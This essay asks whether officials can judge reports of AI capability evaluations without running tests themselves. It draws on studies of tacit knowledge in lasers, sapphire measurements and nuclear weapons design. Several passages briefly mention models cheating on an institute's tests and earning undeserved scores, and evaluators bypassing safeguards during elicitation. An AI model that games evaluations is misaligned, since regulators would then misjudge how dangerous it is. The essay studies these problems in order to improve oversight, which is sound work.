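# Tacit knowledge and learning by doing in judging AI model evaluations

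## What the argument claims about judging AI evaluations

Developers of advanced AI models and a growing number of government institutes evaluate what the models can do and publish reports of the results. An evaluation is a set of tasks given to an AI model under stated conditions, with a rule for scoring the results. Governments increasingly rely on these reports to decide how much danger a model poses. According to one argument, only people who have run evaluations themselves can tell a sound report from a misleading one, because much of the skill comes from practice and cannot be written down. The argument bears on whether a regulator should pay for its own testing laboratory or employ people to read the reports others send in.

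In an invented but ordinary case, an official at a regulator receives a report on a new model's ability to break into computers. The developer gave the model forty challenges, each requiring it to find a "flag", a piece of text hidden in a target system. The model found four flags, and the developer concludes that it would give criminals little help.

A low score like this has at least three possible explanations, and reports often leave readers unable to tell which applies, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The model may lack the skill. The evaluators may have done the elicitation poorly, meaning they didn't use the prompts, tools, settings and computing budget needed to get the model to show what it can do. For example, even an able model will find few flags without a command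 line. Or the model's safeguards may have made it refuse, and nobody tried hard to get round them, as a determined criminal would. All three would produce the same score of four out of forty. The official will let a dangerous tool go on sale if she wrongly trusts the score, or hold up a harmless product if she wrongly doubts it.

### From the choice of tasks to the written report

Evaluators make many decisions before a model sees a task. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, starts with objectives and the choice of evaluations, then moves to the protocol and experiments with elicitation. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) described the work in more detail after its first year of testing, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

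Its staff begin by working out who might do harm with a model, and how. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read as if an inexperienced person wrote them. Since testing directly for the ability to cause large-scale harm would be dangerous, evaluators use stand-in tasks, and then need evidence that these are good substitutes. Evaluations also need broad coverage, because UK AISI found that performance varies greatly across areas of cyber work, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence about the rest.

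Next, in elicitation, evaluators rewrite prompts, adjust settings such as temperature (which governs how predictable or varied the output is), train the model further on similar tasks, and bypass its safeguards. They also build a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. They do all this on practice tasks kept separate from the test tasks, because tuning the setup on the test tasks would make the model look more able than it is. UK AISI conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated user could.

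Then the model attempts the test tasks, usually within a token budget, a limit on the text it may read and write. Each attempt leaves a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. Attempts can fail for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as a broken tool, and how the evaluators handle these failures can change the score. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists several options: fix the failure and rerun the task, patch over it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

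A grader, which may be a program, another AI model or a person, decides whether each attempt succeeded. Flags are easy to grade because a program can check whether the model found the right text. Open-ended answers are harder to grade. At UK AISI, domain experts write a scoring guide, an AI model applies it, and staff calibrate that model against scores from human experts. Staff also need a baseline, which is how well people or other models do on the same tasks. For a human baseline, they have to decide how much time to allow, whether to permit internet access, and how to motivate people to try.

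Officials see little of this. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and metric, the publisher left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where developers and outside parties had reported on the same thing, the outside parties gave 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers none. The results come from leaderboards and company blogs as well as formal model reports, so the percentages may not apply to a dossier that a developer prepares for a regulator. But even the fuller record that *Evaluation Cards* proposes has no direct place for pilot runs or for changes that evaluators make partway through, and leaves these to other documents. Pilot runs and midway changes are often when evaluators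 find out that their setup does not work.

It is also hard to tell from a score how much effort went into a test, because a light test and a thorough one could both produce four out of forty. UK AISI's lightest tier of tests takes a few days, and the institute has low confidence that these tests reach the model's best performance. Its most thorough tier can take expert staff several weeks.

### Running, reading transcripts and reading reports

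The argument for hands-on testing often groups reading transcripts with reading a report and contrasts both with running an evaluation, which makes reading look less informative than it can be. A person running an evaluation chooses the prompts, watches attempts fail, adjusts the scaffold and sees the score change. Someone reading the transcripts sees what the model did in each attempt but cannot try another setup. Someone with only the report sees totals and whatever the developer chose to describe.

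Transcripts contain much that reports leave out. METR's guidance calls for a third party to use them to check how evaluators handled failures. Each failed run should come with a summary of what happened and why, and the reviewer confirms that the evaluators did not leave a fixable problem in place. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how staff at the US Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026), used AI tools on transcripts to find and fix cases where models had cheated on the center's own tests. In the invented case, forty transcripts would quickly show whether the model had refused the tasks or had typed commands into a terminal that never responded, but not what it could have done with a better scaffold.

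*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, makes a related distinction between developing an audit, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. It lists reports as the material for judging evidence about AI models, with additional access if needed.

### Tacit knowledge and learning by doing

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can state in words, figures or code and pass on, like a train timetable or the oven temperature in a recipe. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in practice but have not written down, and perhaps cannot. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) uses cycling as an example. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong theory of how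 she does it. Researchers who film her can identify some of the movements, but a learner who masters those movements still has to discover the knack of combining them. Polanyi later summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell".

Learning by doing means gaining skill by performing a task and seeing how it turns out. For example, a new driver practising reversing into a parking space sees that the car has ended up too far from the kerb or up against it, and adjusts on the next try.

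Polanyi applied the idea to professional judgment as well as bodily skills. He wrote that a medical student can memorize the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until she has learned to apply it at the bedside. A specialist in insects, with some 800,000 known species to tell apart, needs years of professional practice. Both examples involve professional judgment, so they are closer to the official's problem than riding a bicycle is.

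Polanyi's examples also complicate the argument. The medical student learns to diagnose by diagnosing under a teacher who corrects her, not by causing diseases. The examples therefore support the idea that judges need practice at judging real cases, with correction, but they do not by themselves show that a judge must be able to produce what she judges. Staff who read hundreds of transcripts and later learned which evaluations had gone wrong would be practicing in much the way Polanyi had in mind. But he also thought that manual and intellectual skill are often mixed. A doctor who taps a patient's chest must be good at both tapping and interpreting the sound. If elicitation is similar, with the evaluator probing and interpreting at once, reading someone else's results would leave the skill of probing untrained.

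*Tacit Knowledge*, a background paper from the London School of Economics, distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of Polanyi on how tacit such knowledge is. On the weak reading, skilled people can follow rules without having them in words, while on the strong reading nobody could ever put those rules into words. Polanyi seems to have wanted to hold both, though he also thought that connoisseurship survives in science only where nobody has managed to replace it with a measurement. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that if a person knows how to do something, there must be an answer to how it is done, even if that person cannot give it. The weak reading is much better for a regulator, since somebody might still write the rules down.

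### The argument in four steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. Serious flaws in an evaluation are often invisible in the report.
2. Spotting them takes a skill that is largely tacit.
3. People gain that skill from practice with feedback, which running evaluations provides.
4. So a body whose staff only read reports will not acquire the skill.

Readers miss some flaws only because nobody wrote down the relevant fact. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one for its o3 model; outsiders can follow such a change only if the developer documents it. They want developers to disclose, among other things, the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the elicitation techniques and the number of runs. *Declare and Justify* (2024) goes further and would have evaluators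 state and defend their assumptions, including that the stand-in tasks are a good measure of the dangerous ones. If developers did all this, a careful reader could catch many of the flaws she now misses, but not all of them. McCaslin and colleagues accept that outsiders may be unable to replicate even a very detailed report, because the model, the scaffold or the tasks may be private. Evaluators also cannot disclose a better prompt that they never thought of.

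How much of the skill is tacit is an open question. UK AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, yet it wrote that protocol, and NAAIMES has written guidance too, which suggests that both think at least some of the craft can be put into words. Newer tools may also make more of the skill explicit. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents evidence that AI models can infer, from experts' decisions, knowledge that the experts struggle to articulate, and can express it in a way that helps novices. If that method worked on experienced evaluators, and beginners who studied the output began to catch the same flaws, the second premise would be doubtful.

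The premise about feedback seems the strongest. An evaluator who changes a prompt and sees the score jump learns within hours that the earlier setup was weak, while an official who accepts a misleading report may never find out. But this reflects how regulators usually work, and they could change it by telling reviewers later which reports had proved accurate. The conclusion is also limited to what an organization can learn by reading, and a regulator might instead hire people who learned the skill elsewhere.

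### Only, mainly or partly

The strong version of the conclusion is that judgment comes only from running evaluations. One good counterexample would refute it, such as a study in which reviewers who had never run an evaluation caught the serious flaws in reports about as often as experienced evaluators did. The study's organizers would need to know the flaws independently, since agreement between the two groups might only mean that both had missed the same thing.

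A more moderate version holds that judgment comes mainly from running evaluations, though a few gifted people may learn it by reading. This version would be in doubt if most good reviewers had learned most of what they know in some other way, such as from transcripts with feedback or years of conversation with evaluators. It would also be in doubt if a month of such training improved people's judgment as much as a month of running evaluations.

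In the weakest version of the argument, hands-on work is one useful source of judgment among several. This would be false only if such work added nothing, so that reviewers with the same training in reading did equally well with or without it, which is hard to believe. But this version gives a government little help in deciding whether a testing laboratory is worth the money. Under the strong version, a government could not regulate competently without a laboratory or people trained in one.

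### Who argues for it

The officials and researchers who come closest to the argument each make part of it, but none holds the strong version. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that governments and other outsiders could not verify the results of evaluations carried out inside AI companies, and that governments had to develop sophisticated technical expertise of their own. The verification problem was more about access than skill, since even an expert with twenty years of testing experience could not have checked those results. In the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair wrote that he had found one AI researcher in the department in June 2023, and that less than a year later the team had more than thirty. He said the ability to assess risks empirically was critical for informing policymakers,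 which supports having testers but doesn't explain how anyone learns to judge evaluations.

Researchers link practice and skill more plainly. Stein and colleagues advise public institutes to build expertise "by doing audits". Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Clark, at the AI company Anthropic, made a similar case in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They expected that governments that measured AI systems in-house would develop public servants who could analyze increasingly advanced technology and advise other departments. They had modest testing in mind, with no more access than an ordinary customer gets. They also accepted contracting out parts of the work, especially where it needed deeper technical expertise, as long as officials set the objectives and followed the contractors' work closely.

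## Why written reports were not enough to copy laboratory experiments

Studies of scientists trying to copy one another's experiments support the claim that spotting flaws takes a largely tacit skill. Harry Collins, a British sociologist who did much of this work, found that papers left out things other laboratories needed to know, often because their writers did not know these things mattered.

### The TEA laser

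In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser. Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but at high pressure an electric current tends to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. The Canadians avoided this by sending very short pulses of current across the laser rather than along it. The device was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built one before could put together the simplest version in a few days.

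In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the ability to build a TEA laser spread between laboratories. In the summer of 1971, by asking at each laboratory for the names of others, he found seven in Britain that had built the laser or were trying to. To check for others, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work. None of this turned up a new laboratory. He interviewed the scientists in depth, and later did the same at five North American laboratories that had helped to bring the technique to Britain. Of the twelve links in his diagram of who learned from whom, four involved people moving to another laboratory for a long period, and the rest relied on visits and telephone calls.

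Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. He didn't claim it was impossible, since a laboratory might reinvent the device for itself. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it.

The early articles were mostly meant to establish who was first, so their failure is weak evidence of how much writing can convey. A later article was a better test because it gave scale drawings, machining instructions and part numbers. An American laboratory trying to follow it first phoned the authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material after the call. Collins did not yet know whether that attempt would succeed. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge* quotes a later passage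 in which he wrote that scientists who used only published papers had failed, and that some of those papers were this detailed.

Every laboratory that passed on the skill of building the laser already had a working one. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from an intermediary who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both failed. Two failures are weak evidence that teachers always need hands-on experience. But if they did need it for evaluations, a regulator could not train its staff by hiring a teacher who had only read about them.

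Collins's best example of what the papers left out is the length of a wire, which he described in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser drew its current from a large, heavy capacitor through a lead to an electrode at the top. A scientist working from a circuit diagram would stand the capacitor on the bench, and would then need a long lead to reach the electrode. But the laser needed very short pulses, and a long lead has a high inductance, which means that it resists sudden changes in current. Scientists who had visited a successful laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built a frame too. The circuit diagram correctly showed which parts to connect, but not how far apart to place them. Nobody thought to mention the distance because people did not understand that the inductance of the leads was important.

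Scientists who had visited another laboratory often still failed to build a working laser and had to call or visit again, because the laboratories they had learned from did not fully understand their own lasers. One laboratory handed out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British laboratory found this too difficult. But another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked, so a newcomer following the equations could lose months on precision that the laser did not need.

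The evidence in Collins's original paper is less clear-cut than he later suggested in an interview, *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (Fetz and Collins, 2018), where he called his finding "a very clean result". Some scientists deliberately withheld information by answering visitors' questions but volunteering nothing, so some of the knowledge that wasn't passed on was secret rather than tacit. Laboratories also preferred to help people they knew or who had something to offer in return. The well-connected laboratories may have been better at building lasers anyway, and Collins had no way to separate that from the effect of what they learned on their visits.

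### The sapphire measurements

Collins's second case is closer to an AI evaluation, because the scientists were trying to repeat a measurement. Physicists designing detectors for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space, wanted mirrors made of a material that rings for a long time after it is struck. The higher a material's quality factor, or Q, the more slowly the ringing dies away. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million. Some Western scientists began to doubt the Russian figure (Collins 2001, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*).

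To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and records how fast the vibration fades. If energy escapes into the thread, its clamp or the remaining air, the crystal seems worse than it is.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian scientist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it, but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and in mid-June, after another week of work, the group measured a Q of over 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated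 the measurement at Stanford without any Russians present.

The Glasgow scientists said the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to be tempted to accept a Q if several runs in a morning gave the same figure, but Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed it. He also saved time on trial runs by pumping out the chamber for half as long. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread, and used fine silk instead of Glasgow's steel piano wire. He sometimes greased the silk by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

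Personal contact may not have been the only way to succeed. Collins mentions that in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication, using tungsten wire. If it was independent, experienced physicists could replicate the experiment without Checkhov's help, though it took them just as long.

### Five reasons why knowledge fails to travel on paper

Collins used the sapphire case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that people pass on in person and leave out of their papers:

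1. **Concealed knowledge.** Scientists keep the tricks of the trade to themselves, or the journal has no room for them.
2. **Mismatched salience.** An experiment has countless details, and the two sides pay attention to different ones. The expert doesn't realize what the learner needs to hear, and the learner doesn't know what to ask. A book by the Moscow group included a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread, but readers could easily take it for a rough sketch.
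3. **Ostensive knowledge.** Pointing or demonstrating can convey it, but words and pictures can't. With too much grease on the thread the crystal wobbled, and with too little the thread stuck and slipped. A Glasgow physicist judged the right amount by looking at the band of grease left on the crystal.
4. **Unrecognized knowledge.** The expert does something important without realizing that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit by copying. The short capacitor lead seems to belong here.
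5. **Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge.** People can do some things without knowing how, such as forming correct sentences in their native language, and others learn these only by immersion. Collins thought that this played no major part in the sapphire case, because both groups already shared the same scientific language.

Disclosure rules could deal with much of the concealed knowledge in AI evaluations. A reporting standard such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* can also reduce mismatched salience by specifying what readers need to know. But no standard can require a detail that nobody has yet recognized as important. Ostensive knowledge should cause less trouble in software evaluations than in the sapphire experiments, because evaluators can share their exact prompts, code and transcripts, whereas the Russians could not convey the right smear of grease in a journal article. Even with all these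 files, a reader might not know which line of a prompt was crucial to the result.

Collins suggested that experimenters report how difficult their work had been. They could say how many months and runs their first success took, and how many runs a good measurement still takes. With those numbers, the Glasgow group would have known not to stop after a morning. AI developers could similarly report how many setups they tried and whether the score was still rising when they stopped.

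### Which kinds could be written down

In a 2010 book, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three broader kinds. Philosophia Scientiæ's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* summarizes relational tacit knowledge as knowledge that people could put into words but haven't because of how they relate to one another. For example, they may want to keep it secret or may not know what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the balance of Polanyi's cyclist. *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Taber's (2013) review of the book, explains that collective tacit knowledge is located in society. Riding a bicycle through traffic requires it, because the unwritten conventions that cyclists and drivers follow in Amsterdam differ from those in Delhi.

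According to Commoncog, people could write down all relational knowledge, given enough time and effort. Somatic knowledge is harder to put into words. Collins thinks collective knowledge is impossible to write down, but Commoncog disagrees.

Most of what the Glasgow researchers learned from the Moscow group was relational knowledge, which can be explained but often isn't. Most of the skill of elicitation is probably relational too. For example, an evaluator could explain a trick for getting a model to use its tools properly if she knew that somebody needed it. This counts against the strong claim that judgment comes only from running evaluations. Somatic knowledge, which is held in the body, hardly matters to people who work at a keyboard. Collective knowledge may matter more, for example in sensing what other evaluators would accept as a serious effort, but people acquire it by spending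 time in a community, even if they don't do its work.

Writing down relational knowledge can still take a lot of work. According to Commoncog, researchers who specialize in drawing out what experts know often need weeks or months to do it. AI models change so fast that some of the resulting advice would soon be out of date.

### The experimenter's regress

Collins had planned to compare the laser builders with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. In 1972, after his interviews, he realized he couldn't. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so he could easily tell who had learned to build one. But he had no way of knowing which gravitational wave detectors worked, because the physicists disagreed about that. Joseph Weber, an American physicist, said his detector had picked up waves, but his critics said a detector like his should not be able to pick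 up any.

Collins called the problem the experimenter's regress. It runs as follows:

1. To find out whether there are waves that such a detector can pick up, physicists need a good detector.
2. To find out whether a detector is good, they check whether it gives the correct result.
3. The correct result is a signal if there are such waves, and no signal if there are not.
4. They therefore need to know whether there are such waves before they can tell whether the detector is good, which brings them back to the start.

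Repeating the experiment does not settle the dispute, because each side can say that the other did it badly. Collins argues that scientists escape this circle by arguing about other things until most of them agree. Weber's critics persuaded the field that he had made mistakes in his statistics and data handling, and according to Nautilus, physicists had reached a consensus by 1975 that he had not substantiated his claim.

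Allan Franklin, a philosopher of physics, objected that physicists have a better solution in calibration. They can feed a known signal into an instrument and see whether it responds, without first agreeing on what the disputed experiment should show. According to *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Collins holds that calibration cannot validate the results by itself. A known signal helps only if it is enough like the unknown one, and scientists can disagree about that too. On his Cardiff University web page, Collins denies having argued that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. His claim is therefore compatible with scientists having good reasons for the agreements they reach.

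A low AI score raises the same problem. Suppose the official wants to know whether the model that found four flags out of forty is really bad at breaking into computers. She can rely on the score if the test drew out most of what the model can do. But she can't judge whether it did without already knowing what the model can do, which is what she was trying to find out.

A second team might break the circle by trying a better scaffold and finding thirty flags, which would show that the first test was weak. If the second team also found only four flags, the official would learn less, because both tests might be weak in the same way. Similarly, the Glasgow group's runs often agreed with one another when the Q was still far too low.

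The sapphire case also shows why low results deserve more suspicion than high ones. Collins notes that energy can leak out of the crystal in many ways, while almost nothing can add energy by accident, so mistakes usually make the reading too low. Poor elicitation can likewise hide a model's ability in many ways. The comparison isn't exact, because a model can earn an undeserved high score by cheating or by having seen the answers in training. Once evaluators have ruled these out, they know that a model that found thirty flags can find that many, but a model that found only four might have been able to find more. Evaluators can calibrate their own methods by testing a model whose abilities they know because they hid them on purpose.

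### How far the comparison holds

Laser builders could see at once whether their laser worked, yet they still could not learn the skill from papers. An official who never finds out whether she judged a report correctly might do worse. But this lack of feedback also weakens the comparison. Collins could identify the people with the skill because their lasers worked. There is no equally clear way to identify people who are good at judging AI evaluations, so nobody can easily check whether they learned from practice, conversation or reading. Even people who run evaluations get only part of the laser builder's feedback. They can see when a change raises the score, but they cannot tell from any score that there is nothing left to find.

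Building a device is also different from judging somebody else's work. In the sapphire study, after only a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow scientists were convinced, correctly, that the Russian results were right. They had not seen a high reading and would not get one themselves for about another year, but they had watched how carefully the Russians worked. Later, in Glasgow, Checkhov told them that a certain change would make the reading worse, and it did.

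This counts against the idea that people can judge only what they can do. It does not help a regulator that relies on document review, judging an evaluation from its report and supporting papers without testing the model, because the Glasgow scientists were experienced experimenters who had watched the work in person. Some of the Western scientists who wrongly doubted the results had known them mainly from a distance. Such trust can also be misplaced. Checkhov was mistaken about the crystal he left behind, and the group went on believing him. He turned out to be right about sapphire, but the group might have trusted an impressive visitor with a false result for just as long.

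Trevor Pinch, a sociologist who had worked with Collins, raised a more basic difficulty in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins* (2013). He sees a tension between Collins's two best-known ideas. The idea of tacit knowledge is realist, in that some people really have a skill that others lack, while the experimenter's regress is constructivist, in that scientists settle among themselves what counts as a correct result. Pinch also questions some of the examples that Collins uses as evidence.

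The case for hands-on testing has the same tension when it draws on both ideas. If nobody can tell a good test from a bad one without already knowing the answer, experienced evaluators can't either. Their experience can help only if they can recognize signs of a bad test without knowing the right score, such as a transcript full of error messages. Boyd (2021), in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, likewise looks for ways to justify experimental decisions without resorting to a strong form of constructivism. But the more signs of a bad test there are, and the easier they are to describe, the more of them a trained reader could find without running the test.

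### Replication in psychology

Collins did his laser study before scientists could post their code and data online, so better documentation might have solved the problem since then. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) looked into this possibility in psychology, where many researchers now try to make their work easy to repeat. They followed sixteen Dutch-funded projects that tried to replicate important earlier studies. They interviewed all the lead researchers and about twenty of their colleagues, and observed the work in six projects.

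Many of the researchers expected to follow the original instructions step by step but found them vague or incomplete. One praised the original paper for its detail but said her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to its authors. Some skills also took practice. An assistant who had to make participants feel stressed learned to be "strict and cold" by copying her supervisor, who liked trainees to go through the experiment as participants first. Modern protocols had gaps too, but a laboratory manager on several large replications could often fill them by writing to the authors or holding a video call. This is encouraging for a regulator, which can ask a developer questions even if it has no laboratory.

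The psychologists also dealt with the experimenter's regress by registering their methods and their criteria for a successful replication before collecting data. In one project, where the original study had reported a success rate of 98 percent, the team argued over whether to require 50 or 75 percent and chose 75. Much of the argument therefore took place before anyone knew which side the results would favor, though some disagreement remained afterward. In a study run at several laboratories, some team members thought the results strongly supported the original finding despite missing the registered criteria in some of the laboratories, and the team debated for a long time how to describe them. A regulator and a developer could similarly agree before a test on how much elicitation would be enough, although they might agree on too little.

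The study's most direct support for hands-on experience is what the researchers said about reading. One said that doing a replication "makes you very critical of what you read". Another said that she could no longer read an article without noticing how much information was missing, and that colleagues who had never done a replication wondered why she was being so difficult. These are their own impressions, and Brenninkmeijer and colleagues did not test whether the researchers had become better at telling sound papers from unsound ones. They may simply have come to doubt more papers, including good ones. Their critical reading may also have come from the months they spent going through someone else's protocol and questioning its authors about the gaps, which a reviewer could do without running the experiment.

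## What happened to weapons designers' judgment when testing stopped

Unlike the laser builders and the Glasgow physicists, who were trying to acquire a skill that others had, American nuclear weapons designers already had the skill. They believed it came from testing, which the United States stopped in 1992. Three years later Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued that the skill could disappear. Their article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), is partly about people who had to judge whether a device would work without being able to test it, which is closer to the official's problem than building a laser is.

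### How a skill could be lost

Unlike explicit knowledge, which can be kept in documents, tacit knowledge survives only if people practice it and teach it to others. MacKenzie and Spinardi reasoned that if designing nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge, a break of perhaps two generations in design and production could destroy that knowledge. A country could make the weapons again, but it would have to reinvent them, even if it had all the old drawings. They called this "uninvention", in answer to the common view that nobody can uninvent the bomb.

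Part of their evidence came from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Physicists understood the basic idea of the bomb by early 1943, and some expected the rest to be easy. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems, and the first plan had room for fewer than fifty staff. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on practical problems the physicists had underestimated.

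MacKenzie and Spinardi also traced how the ability to build nuclear weapons spread. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, gave its scientists a detailed description of an American bomb, and they set out to copy it. Copying it still took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original, and the project's leader said they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though it had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war.

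These delays are weak evidence about design skill because each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, which was usually a much bigger job than the design. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that they could not separate the two causes of delay. They also reported that the first test in every overseas program seems to have succeeded, in most cases without much personal contact with earlier designers. This counts against their argument, because some of those tests should have failed if the skill passed only from person to person.

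### What designers meant by judgment

The evidence most relevant to AI evaluations comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff, mostly from Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American design laboratories. The interviewers had no security clearance, so they asked how designers worked, not about particular weapons.

Designers described judgment as a feel for what would and would not work. It included knowing which parts of a computer simulation to trust, and whether aging or a change in manufacturing would affect a weapon. They needed it because tests were too expensive and too politically sensitive to cover every possibility. Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995) wrote in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, that the simulation programs could run to a million lines, but designers insisted that the programs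 did not remove the need for human judgment.

Even after a test, designers could disagree about what had happened. One designer explained that most of the data gave only the sum of everything that had happened during the explosion, so several models could account for the same result. A model might fit one set of circumstances and be completely wrong in another. Similarly, several explanations could account for the official's score of four flags out of forty.

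One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but could not, because the knowledge was "too dynamic". New designers instead learned as apprentices, taking their simulations and interpretations of test results to senior colleagues who had been through many tests. A newcomer with a good background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

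Apprentices therefore learned both by seeing how tests turned out and by having experienced people tell them where their reasoning had gone wrong. The interviews cannot show how much each contributed. This matters a great deal for a regulator, which could arrange for experienced people to give such feedback without building a laboratory.

Some of the designers' work resembled document review. When a component was nicked or scratched in the factory, the plant sent a report to the laboratory, and a designer decided whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled roughly 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. They could judge the damage from reports, but they belonged to a group that had learned its trade through testing.

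### Reasons for doubt

Among the objections MacKenzie and Spinardi raised to their own argument was that the designers had an interest in stressing what only they could know, since many were fighting a test ban that threatened their work. But the minority who favored a ban also thought tacit knowledge was important, and so did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to argue that simulation was enough. This weakens the objection, although people on both sides of the debate belonged to the same profession and may have shared a high opinion of it.

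Most of the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little room for error, and experienced judgment may matter less for simpler ones. Engineers can also bring relevant skills from other industries, and knowing that a task is possible makes it easier. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore conclude tentatively that tacit knowledge plays an important part in developing weapons, and that losing it would slow a country down.

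In 1958 the United States began a voluntary pause in testing that lasted three years. Designers who remembered it said that people trusted their simulations more as the pause went on, especially young designers after their senior colleagues had left. "You start[ed] to believe your calculations," one said. When testing resumed, a test of how aging affected weapons showed that scientists had badly underestimated the problem, which raised doubts about many weapons in the stockpile.

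Three years was too short for a generation's skill to disappear. But without tests to correct them, the designers grew more confident while their knowledge stayed much the same. This is only one episode, and some of the designers were arguing for more tests when they recalled it thirty years later. Still, it is a rare case where people judged weapons for a time without testing and then found out how well they had done.

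### After the last test

Hugh Gusterson, an American anthropologist, started fieldwork at Livermore in 1987, when its managers insisted that nobody could be sure of aging weapons without tests. He describes what followed in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* The laboratory's only public dissenter was Ray Kidder, a veteran designer who thought experienced designers could vouch for the weapons if the country replaced old ones as they wore out.

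In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, invited Kidder and two other physicists to debate the matter with the laboratories' directors in front of her. On the second afternoon one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories got the same resources as before. The government agreed and set up the Stockpile Stewardship program. Its budget began at $4.5 billion a year and later passed $8 billion.

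Within a decade, Livermore's managers went from calling tests essential to saying the laboratory could manage without them. Both positions protected its budget, so neither is good evidence of what designers needed. Gusterson's observations of daily life there are more helpful. He found that designers earned their reputations when their devices performed as they had predicted. Testing was also "the locus of apprenticeship", so when it ended, the laboratory needed new ways to train people and to decide whose opinion counted.

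Laura McNamara, an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos from 1997, heard the same worry from the designers. In *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (McNamara, 2006), a senior designer said that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but designers had only nuclear tests. "Now who certifies the experts," he asked, and who would certify their replacements? Between 1993 and 1996, the laboratory also hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left.

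The laboratories tried to preserve what departing staff knew. They scanned drawings and reports, and filmed groups of veterans talking about old projects. McNamara spent an afternoon with a retired scientist who was annotating data from a test in the 1980s. He told her that many things could affect the quality of such data, and that someone who had never worked on a test might not know to allow for them. "This is all in my head," he said. The effort has continued, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) now has a division that connects its records of past design and testing with present work.

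McNamara doubted that archives could do much by themselves. The people who wrote a memo before a test knew what it was for, but a later reader may not once the work around it has ended. She thought training programs did more good. At Los Alamos, senior designers set up a two-year classified course, called TITANS, for newcomers who had never seen a test. Each student wrote a thesis and defended it before a committee that included senior designers. In the lectures, veterans mixed technical lessons with stories of brilliant fixes and embarrassing failures. One young physicist who told her "I'm learning the lore" worked alongside two of the laboratory's most respected designers.

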